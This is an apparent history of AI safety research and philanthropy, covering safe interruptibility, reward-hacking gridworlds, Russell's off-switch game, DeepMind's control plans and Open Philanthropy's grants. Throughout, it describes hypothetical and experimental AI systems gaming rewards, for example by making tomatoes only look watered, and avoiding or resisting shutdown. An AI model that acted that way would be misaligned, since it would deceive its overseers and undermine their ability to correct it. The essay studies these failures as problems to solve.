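The technical research lasted longer than the governance schemes. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on a version of the shutdown problem that MIRI had studied. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside, and that people stop and carry in when it rains.

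Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a trip outside to fetch boxes, nothing if people interrupt the trip, and 6 points for sorting boxes indoors. If people interrupt half the trips, the average trip earns 5, so a robot that learns from these averages will stay indoors, even though its owners wanted the boxes from outside. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some common learning methods avoid this problem because they estimate what a trip would earn if the robot kept making its own best choices. That estimate stays at 10 however often people step in. The result covers only what a system learns from past interruptions. A system that can plan ahead could still predict an interruption and avoid it.

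Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of tests called *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017. Each test is a small grid with two scores, a reward that the AI sees and a hidden measure of what the designers want. In one world, the AI earns reward for every tomato that appears to be watered. It can water the tomatoes or step onto a square with a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Two standard learning systems chose the bucket. The tomato world was a small, repeatable version of the failure that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described in stories, and other researchers could use it to test a proposed fix.

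A former member of DeepMind's safety team writes in *What just happened?* that by 2018 Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had recently founded the technical AGI safety team and a secretive "AGI team", which some employees nicknamed the "danger team". Few people at DeepMind took AGI as seriously as these two teams did, and both had trouble recruiting. The safety team mostly hired people without a traditional machine learning background.

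The AGI team trained AI systems to control characters in simulated worlds. For a while it worked on a huge world called Gaia, where the characters would hunt and eat one another, in the hope that they would become intelligent roughly as animals had. The former member doesn't think anything came of it. Meanwhile, members of the safety team were using human feedback to train characters in game-like environments to follow instructions in ordinary language, and a larger group at DeepMind later took up similar work. So the two kinds of research were hard to separate, as one would expect from Legg's chicken-and-egg argument. Safety researchers also helped start DeepMind's work on large language models in 2020.

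The former member calls this a "self-sabotaging" safety strategy and thinks many of the arguments for it were rationalisations. They have a point about incentives, since a safety researcher at an AI company gains status by making its systems work. But the post gives stronger evidence that safety work made AI more useful than that the people doing it were insincere. A system that ignores instructions is both less safe and less useful, so almost any success in controlling it will also improve the product.

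### What they say in 2025 and 2026

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Legg co-wrote and DeepMind published in April 2025, treats AGI by 2030 as plausible and proposes two lines of defence. Developers should train a model to have good aims, using other AI systems to help people find faults in its answers. In case this fails, they should also monitor and restrict the model as a company would an employee it doesn't fully trust. These correspond to Bostrom's two families of control methods, but DeepMind gives much more weight than he did to limiting what a system can do.

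Legg has also argued in interviews since 2023 that a model able to reason step by step could think through the ethics of an action before taking it, and that people could check its reasoning. This would be an advantage over a system that just reacts, but only if the written reasoning is the reasoning the model actually uses and the model acts on its conclusion.

Hassabis remains confident about the technical problem. At Davos in January 2026 he called it "very tractable" if the best minds had enough time and worked together, but much harder if they raced one another. An interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other major company agreed to one, and he replied, "I think so" (quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He added that he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close.

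In June, Demis Hassabis warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, as the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported. In July, he proposed a possible remedy in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The United States would set up a body to examine the most advanced models, and this body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. Companies would share new models with it 30 days before launch, according to Semafor. One critic, Eli Tyre, asked whether the scheme would cover a model that a company used internally to build a stronger one but never released. That is a serious gap, because the founders' oldest fear was of AI that improves AI, which can happen without a public launch.

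In August Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind and became its chairman. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". He is now freer to argue for a slowdown, but he has less authority to order one because Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab. Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said the company had to "accelerate all this work".

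In September, Hassabis supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). A month later he told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years. He also said that legislating before people understand the technology would almost certainly produce bad rules, and that bad rules are worse than none, as the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reported.

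### How much the founders' intentions mattered

There is little reason to doubt that Legg and Hassabis meant what they said. Legg talked about extinction when doing so could only make him look odd, and the founders spent years trying to put their technology under outside oversight. People who wanted only power or money would be unlikely to do that.

But the plan depended on DeepMind having a large lead over everyone else and on Hassabis having the final say on when to stop. He gave up the final say in 2014 in return for computing power. DeepMind lost its lead around 2019, when it underestimated how much language models would improve with size. Five months after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". By then a pause at DeepMind alone would mostly have helped OpenAI.

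In 2011 Legg warned that once the mainstream took AGI seriously, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. DeepMind could not make its rivals careful, and its success helped start such a race, because Musk helped found OpenAI partly to keep Google from controlling AGI.

The company can reply that AGI was coming anyway and that the world is better off with people like Hassabis among those leading its development. Without DeepMind, Google would still have had Google Brain, and probably fewer people working on safety. DeepMind also used its resources for science. AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024, and researchers can use its predictions for free.

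This defence depends on whether the race would have happened without DeepMind. Mallaby leans toward thinking it was inevitable. The reviewer on LessWrong is unconvinced, and points out that countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons even when they were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today.

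## The Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell and control as mainstream AI research

DeepMind's three founders also helped organise the conference that made AI safety respectable among AI researchers. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held it in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn paid for it, and 79 people took part, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

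Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Soares and Christiano were there, along with Vernor Vinge, Robin Hanson and Bill Hibbard. So were many people who had never worked on the control problem, including the president of the main association of AI researchers, Google's chief lawyer and several economists. The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a programme that covered jobs and legal liability as well as superintelligence. One afternoon session, with talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman, was about whether "friendly AI" was possible, feasible and likely to happen. These questions are close to whether control can be solved in principle and whether it can be solved in time. The open letter that came out of the conference does not include them.

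The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the goal as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It didn't mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that more than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January. By the end of the year, more than 8,600 people had signed. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and thought fears of an AI takeover were silly, could sign the same letter as Yudkowsky. The signatures made it easier for young academics to work on safety, but they are weak evidence that the signatories believed in the control problem.

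### Safety as ordinary engineering

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the published version of a longer document that came with the letter, divided the technical work into four parts. Verification covers whether engineers built the system right, validity covers whether they built the right system, and security covers how to keep attackers out. Control covers whether people can still fix a system after they have built it wrong and turned it on.

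"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates a validity problem with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because the robot can empty its own container, it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. Bostrom's paperclip factory involves the same kind of mistake, but any engineer can take the vacuum cleaner example seriously without having an opinion about superintelligence.

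The document then used the same four headings for the long term, which made controlling a superintelligence look like a continuation of work on self-driving cars. It argued that the chance of human-level AI need not be high to justify some research, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. It also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

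Russell and colleagues wrote that both theoretical and practical work on corrigibility "appears tractable and useful". They were less sure about MIRI's problem of how a self-improving system could trust its successors, and they allowed that confining an AI might prove "prohibitively difficult" in general. But they concluded that researchers have a duty to make AI beneficial and wrote, without giving an argument, that "we believe that this is possible".

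Using the same headings for the short-term and long-term parts was a good way to recruit researchers, but it hid an important difference. In the short-term part, "control" means things like handing the steering wheel back to a driver. In the long-term part, it means shutting down a system that has a reason to avoid being shut down. Success at the first may be little evidence of success at the second, because a car doesn't resist the handover.

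### Where Musk's money went

Musk gave the institute $10 million for research in the same month. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for a total of $105 million. On 1 July the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1.2 million of that. The individual grants on the institute's list add up to $6.7 million.

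The table sorts the grants by their summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Several would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, strategy and long-term policy | 5 | $1.79m | 27% |
| Making AI reliable, secure and easier to explain | 9 | $1.56m | 23% |
| Teaching AI human preferences or ethics | 8 | $1.41m | 21% |
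| Law, economics, weapons and research ethics | 6 | $0.86m | 13% |
| Keeping self-improving or very advanced AI safe | 5 | $0.63m | 9% |
| Workshops and training | 4 | $0.45m | 7% |

The largest grant was $1.5 million for a policy centre that Bostrom would run. Russell came next with $342,727 for research on how AI can learn what people want. MIRI's main grant was $250,000. Research on the safety of machines that rewrite themselves, the oldest part of the field, received less than a tenth of the money.

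Deep learning got even less attention. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642 to study when deep networks go wrong, but few other projects were mainly about deep learning. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) noted that the topic was under-represented and suggested that strong teams may have withdrawn because the applications were long and the grants small. The institute had told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000.

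No grant set out to test whether people can control an AI more capable than themselves. A few came near the question:

- Owain Evans's team at Oxford planned to study how AI could learn preferences from people who make mistakes. It would also ask whether this method could ever teach an AI the whole of human values.
- Bart Selman received $24,950 to estimate, from the mathematics of how hard problems are to compute, whether superhuman AI is feasible and how fast it might arrive. This tests whether the danger is real, but not whether anyone can control it.
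- Bas Steunebrink's team in Switzerland argued that proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions. It then promised a different method, which would test such machines as they grew.
- Wendell Wallach's workshops began from the question of whether engineers can ensure that AI is always safe and controllable, but their purpose was to draw up a plan for doing so.

Computer science has a long tradition of proving that certain things are impossible, and a programme with the money to study whether superhuman AI was feasible could also have studied whether it was controllable. A funder could reasonably reply that researchers find the limits of a method by trying to make it work, and MIRI's work on the shutdown problem had taught people something in that way. Tallinn's remarks at the launch suggest why nobody thought to study whether control was possible. He compared building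 advanced AI to launching a rocket, where people first maximise acceleration and then also need to "focus on steering". In this comparison, the rocket will launch regardless and somebody will find a way to steer it.

### Russell's diagnosis

Stuart Russell gave the most developed argument that people could control AGI. His textbook had taught a generation of students that an intelligent machine is one that acts to achieve its objectives. People supply the objectives, and the machine finds the best way to achieve them. Russell came to believe that this definition was mistaken. People can't write down everything they care about, so the objective will be wrong, as it was when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A more capable machine will do more damage in pursuing a wrong objective.

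A fixed objective also brings in Omohundro's drive for self-preservation, which Russell summed up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Russell proposed to change the definition of AI. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from what people do. Yudkowsky's 2001 design for a Friendly AI had relied on a similar idea. Russell's group expressed the idea as mathematically defined games, proved theorems about them, and published the results at the main AI conferences.

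The first was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to invent in the 1990s, works out a person's goals from their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two problems with using it to align an AI. One is that the AI may adopt the person's goals as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The other problem is that a person who silently makes coffee as fast as possible is a poor teacher.

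"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot and the robot a reason to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed separately.

In their example, Anna values a paperclip at 52 cents and a staple at 48 cents. She can make two items while the robot watches. The robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. It can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

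If Anna just does what is best for her, she makes two paperclips, worth $1.04. The robot learns that she prefers paperclips but not by how much. Its best guess is that she values them at 75 cents, halfway between 50 cents and a dollar, so it makes 90 of them, worth $46.80 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only $1, but the robot concludes that she hardly minds which she has. It then makes 50 of each, worth $50 to her, so she gains $3.20 by giving up four cents.

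The weakness of such games is their small size. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up from Russell's group, found a much faster way to solve them and tested it on a cooking task with three ingredients and several possible recipes. The paper still described the method as "far from addressing value alignment" in the real world.

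### The off-switch game

Russell's group then applied the same idea to the shutdown problem, where MIRI had found no way to do better than making an AI indifferent to its off switch. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action that may help or harm its owner. Suppose that the action is worth either +10 or −8 to the owner, with equal chance, and that the owner knows which. The robot doesn't, and it has three options:

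1. It can act at once, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1 on average.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The owner will allow it if it is worth +10 and switch the robot off if it is worth −8, so waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The robot waits and has no reason to disable the off switch, because the owner would use it only to stop an action that was bad for what the robot cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad and the owner always chooses correctly.

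Waiting benefits the robot here only because of what the owner knows. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act immediately.

The result becomes much weaker if the robot is confident or the human makes mistakes. In the next table, the payoffs are the same and the human misjudges good and bad actions equally often.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if the human never errs | Wait, if the human errs 10% of the time | Robot waits if the human errs less than |
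|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 4.1 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8.02 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | never |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.08 by waiting, so a slight delay or a slightly careless owner is enough to make it go ahead. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting and will ignore any human who might be wrong.

Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might think of adults the same way. It would know far more than they do about the effects of its plans, so their objections would often look like mistakes. In the game, the human knows the value of the action and the robot doesn't. People would still know more than a superintelligence about what they want, but much less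 about what the action would do.

MIRI's researchers made a different objection. Yudkowsky argued that an AI defers to people only while it has something to learn from them, so once it has learned all it can about their wishes, it has no reason to let them switch it off. Russell replied that an AI that really knew what people wanted would be right to carry on, and that human preferences are too complicated and changeable for it ever to be sure. This is a good answer if the machine's uncertainty is well founded, but a machine can also be sure and wrong. Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, showed in 2017 that a robot may ignore a correct order to shut down if its programmers make a mistake in the range of preferences it considers possible.

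This is the most serious problem, because people most need an off switch when they have designed the machine badly, and Russell's guarantee does not cover that case. The game still described a machine with a positive incentive to preserve people's ability to stop it, which MIRI's approach had not done. This is some evidence that corrigibility is solvable in principle.

### What "provably beneficial" promised

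In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million, and the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute also contributed. The centre aimed to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial" systems. Russell said at the launch that good intentions would not be enough and that people needed formal proofs.

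"Provably beneficial" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Russell and colleagues had explained in 2015 that a proof about an AI has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system's behaviour will meet these requirements". The assumptions may be false, and the requirements may not be what people want. Russell and colleagues also said that nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one, because "beneficial" has no formal definition. Russell's later approach partly avoids this problem with a theorem that refers to human preferences without specifying them. The theorem would show that people are better off with the machine than without it, whatever they want. But it still depends on an assumption about how people's behaviour reveals their preferences, and no one has a good mathematical description of that relationship.

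The leading companies train language models on human ratings, which fits Russell's idea that machines should learn what people want. But developers usually depart from his approach by turning the ratings into a single score and training the model to maximise it. This brings back the fixed objective Russell wanted to avoid, and the model's uncertainty about human preferences does not affect whether it accepts being switched off.

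### From steering to stopping

The institute continued to bring researchers and companies together for several years. In January 2017 it held a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting at Asilomar in California. All three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, including Tallinn, gave talks or sat on panels, according to the centre's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The participants agreed on 23 principles, keeping only those with at least 90 per cent support. They wanted strict safety and control measures for AI that improves itself, and cooperation between developers so that nobody would cut corners on safety. They also thought people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. None of the principles covered what should happen if nobody knew how to control superintelligence.

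DeepMind's founders supported the principles, which companies could endorse while competing harder than ever. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter that instead asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. In the letter, the institute complained that developers were racing to build minds that not even they could "understand, predict, or reliably control". More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk, Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

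No leading laboratory paused, and the letter didn't explain what researchers could do in six months that they had failed to do in the previous eight years. But *Timeline of AI safety* dates the wider movement for a pause from this letter, which showed that respectable scientists could ask for one in public. The institute could risk annoying the companies because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had given it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

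In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that mathematical proof was the only path to controllable AGI. They proposed having a powerful AI write a program and a proof that the program meets a safety requirement. People would run the program only if a simple checker accepted the proof. Finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but checking one is easy and doesn't require trusting the AI that found it. This avoids Good's problem of having to trust a machine before knowing how to make it trustworthy. It doesn't help with writing the requirement, which Tegmark and Russell had already called impossible to verify in 2015. For example, proving that a program never sends data to the internet is far easier than proving that it never harms anyone.

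In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its statement says the prohibition should not end before there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Russell signed and said this was not really a ban, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute's website now lists 134,015 signatures.

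The heads of the main industrial laboratories signed the 2015 letter, which called for research but required nothing of them. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the 2025 letter. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed both.

Tegmark and Russell still treat control as solvable in principle in 2026, but they no longer expect researchers to solve it in time unless governments make developers wait. In February, speaking about a dispute over military use, Tegmark said that people's safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked for laws instead. The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March, still aims for "trustworthy AI" that helps people without replacing them. The institute has therefore come close to Bill Joy's relinquishment, which most of the founders rejected in 2000, but Joy wanted people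 to give up certain knowledge, whereas the institute wants them to acquire it before they build.

It is unclear how scientists could reach the consensus that the statement requires. If Shane Legg was right that safety theory stays shaky until people understand AGI in concrete terms, they may have to build something close to a superintelligence before they can agree that it is controllable. A proof would avoid this problem because scientists could check it before switching the machine on, but they would also have to agree that it proved the right property.

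## How Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy decided what to fund

Long before 2025, donors faced Shane Legg's difficulty when they had to decide whether to pay for safety research, since nobody knew what an AGI would look like. Jaan Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky argued about this on a phone call on 10 May 2011, which Dario Amodei also joined. Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute, while Karnofsky doubted that it deserved GiveWell's recommendation. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript of the call and six weeks of follow-up emails.

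### Was 2011 too early?

Tallinn admitted he knew little about the institute's research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, and he wanted it to build tools next, such as the tripwires that Bostrom later described. Karnofsky said this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in the double digits, and that he felt like someone with a terminal disease who looks for a cure even if the timing is bad.

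He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or that the obvious way to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky thought that people who knew nothing about bombs were unlikely to have useful advice for the bomb squad.

Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky found that reasonable. But Karnofsky expected people to have many powerful specialised AIs first. He thought an AI that could do only philosophy, but did it better than any human, might quickly reproduce everything the institute had worked out and go much further. The institute's early work would then be wasted even if the danger from AGI was real.

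Tallinn answered that nobody could count on such a system appearing in time. He added that most of the developers of specialised AI he had met were unaware of the safety problem, and that those who knew about it had often learned of it from the institute. I find this second point the better reply, because a research tool helps only if its owners know what to ask it, and somebody has to work out the questions beforehand.

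### An AI that only gives advice

In the emails, Karnofsky described an AGI that would work like Google Maps:

1. The user tells it a goal.
2. It predicts what each possible action would lead to, using a fixed set of data.
3. It scores the actions by how well they serve the goal.
4. It displays the best one, with an explanation, and stops.

Tallinn had three worries. The program might do damage while working out its predictions, for instance by taking over more computers to answer a hard question. Somebody could turn it into an agent by adding a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for an action and then carry that action out. And competition would push its owners to let it improve itself.

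Karnofsky replied that people can predict the results of an action without performing it, so a program should be able to as well. He thought the program's owners would be afraid to let it act freely and would have little need to, because it could design superweapons for them without that freedom. He agreed that such an AGI would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because of what its owners might want, and he thought research on Friendly AI would not help much against greedy owners.

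Tallinn gave this scenario a probability of less than 10 per cent because it required too many things to be true at once: the first AGI had to be an adviser, it had to have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build an agent. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be about 51 per cent. Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed little about computers and mostly about how people would behave.

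Tallinn has turned out to be closer to the truth on that question, since companies now sell AI agents and use AI to help develop more AI. Karnofsky also doubted that a general intelligence could learn by trial and error without a perfect simulation of the world. He expected people to work out how the human brain makes predictions and then run the same method on better hardware. Developers instead used deep learning, and they still understand little of what their systems have learned.

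### Karnofsky's case against the institute

A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He supposed that the institute had built an AGI it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The programmers might have chosen the wrong goals or translated the right ones into mathematics incorrectly. The AI's picture of the world might also contain a flaw that showed up only after it had changed its surroundings. He thought complex plans usually fail when people can't test and adjust them, and he quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography in support.

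Karnofsky's main argument was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best serve some purpose, but a tool shows people the result, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps has no reason to deceive a driver because it isn't trying to get the car anywhere. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked as a tool, so AGI probably would too. People could also use a tool to predict what a set of goals would lead to before giving those goals to an agent. He thought the institute was making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging people to build agents.

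Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would not slow down to use a theory of Friendliness either, so the world needed security measures against reckless people. This is a good point about the most reckless developers, but he overlooked those who are in a hurry and would still use a safety method if it took little extra time or money.

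He also thought the institute's story required a long chain of events, the same complaint Tallinn had made about his. He saw a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant. One reason was that programmers judged IBM's quiz-playing system Watson by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Apple's assistant Siri by whether it was helpful. Making a program more intelligent might therefore be much the same as making it do what people want. Companies later trained language models on human ratings in much this way, though this doesn't show what a system will do when nobody is rating it.

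The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky complained that the institute lacked impressive endorsements, and that even Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil had not publicly supported its specific views. He saw no evidence that its staff were unusually rational, although they seemed to think they were. The money stolen in 2009 was 22 per cent of that year's $541,080 budget.

Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. He and Yudkowsky both rejected this argument because anyone can claim a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to set their money aside and wait for a better organisation. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or not yet clearly answered.

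### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) dealt only with the tool argument. He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and an AGI certainly couldn't check every possible plan, so it would have to be good at inventing plans. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists spent 30 years finding a program that solves any cube in 20 moves or fewer, and they had to do original mathematics and write new kinds of software. An adviser that could outdo them would need the same abilities, which would make it much less like Google Maps.

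It would also have to explain itself. The chess computer Deep Blue could tell a player to move a pawn, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible moves. If people insist on explanations they can follow, the program must choose its words for their effect on the reader, which can go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky took from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the prediction was accurate.

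The example doesn't quite refute Karnofsky, because the program he described displays its results without choosing its words for their effects. But nobody could use a display of billions of moves. Karnofsky's design is safe only if people can understand a plain account of what the program has calculated, and he had assumed they usually could.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a lot of software already acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares too quickly for anyone to approve each order. He predicted that people would take themselves out of the process when their advice was slow or added little. This was the most accurate forecast in the exchange, and it explains why an AI sold as a tool can still come to act on its own.

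He ended by arguing that the world needed full-time specialists in Friendly AI, who could judge whether a tool was safer. This was a reasonable argument for having such specialists, but it did not show that donors should fund the ones at his institute.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had doubted the institute's fears mainly because so few experts shared them. He had assumed that the other experts knew of a good counterargument but weren't bothering to make it, and he thought the tool argument might be this counterargument. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he explains how he came to think that no such counterargument existed.

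In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues had no concrete reason to dismiss the risk and were either uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious. When he skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out, he thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more carefully, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool argument. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico confirmed that his earlier guess had been wrong.

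He also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, made him think an agent might be much easier to build than a tool. He had also expected AGI to be transparent, but people found it extremely hard to see how a deep learning system reached its answers. These two developments undermined his 2012 proposal more than anything Yudkowsky had written.

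But Karnofsky says the biggest factor was what he learned about the experts. It was reasonable for this to change his mind, since he had treated their silence as evidence and then discovered that most of them had never considered the question. It also means that who took the problem seriously influenced him more than any new argument about whether people could control an AGI. In a shorter version, *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) added that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

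### Important, neglected and tractable

By then Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which GiveWell had created with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy chose causes by asking whether a problem was important, others were neglecting it, and more money would help. In 2016, Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI met all three criteria.

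The importance came from what he called transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but the stakes were high enough for the risk to matter. If, for illustration, transformative AI brought a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, the overall risk by 2036 would be 0.5 per cent, or 37 million expected deaths in a world of 7.4 billion people.

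He thought the problem was neglected because few organisations worked on it, and the people in them had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Musk, the largest donor to the 2015 grants, had turned his attention to OpenAI.

Karnofsky's main doubt had always been whether anyone could do useful work so early, because he had expected AI to change so much that the research would become irrelevant. This concern mattered less if transformative AI might be only 20 years away, and he had since heard about problems that researchers could already study. One was that an AI that learns from rewards might tamper with the sensor that reports them. Like Yudkowsky's smile-maximising AI, it might pass every test while it was too weak to discover how to do this.

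Karnofsky added that even if the research proved useless, funding it would increase the number of technically skilled people who understood the problem. This made the case more robust but also harder to disprove, since almost any competent project trains somebody. "Tractable" meant only that extra money would do some good, and he did not argue that researchers would learn to control AGI in time.

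Before committing, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoke to 25 of them. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky worried about being in an echo chamber.

He did not want to pay for a campaign to restrain AI. He thought regulation would probably be unhelpful at that stage, because it might slow useful technology or drive research underground or abroad, which Yudkowsky had also feared in 2001. He was willing to fund careful analysis of when governments should step in, even if the only result was a case against stepping in for the foreseeable future.

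### Grants from 2015 to 2017

The next table totals Open Philanthropy's main AI safety grants in these years. It leaves out grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, which also studied other dangers.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | 65% |
| Russell's centre at Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 12% |
| MIRI | August 2016 and October 2017 | $4,250,000 | 9% |
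| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | 5% |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | October 2017 | $1,450,016 | 3% |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | March and May 2017 | $1,362,600 | 3% |
| Future of Life Institute | August 2015 | $1,186,000 | 3% |
| **Total** | | **$46,204,166** | **100%** |

The Future of Life Institute's share went toward the research programme Musk had started, as Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015) records.

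Open Philanthropy's grant to Russell was to last five years. Open Philanthropy (2016) wanted an academic centre where researchers could learn about safety and perhaps build careers in it, and noted that philanthropists who successfully create new fields very often fund such centres. It estimated a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. It renewed the grant in 2021 and more than doubled it, to $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

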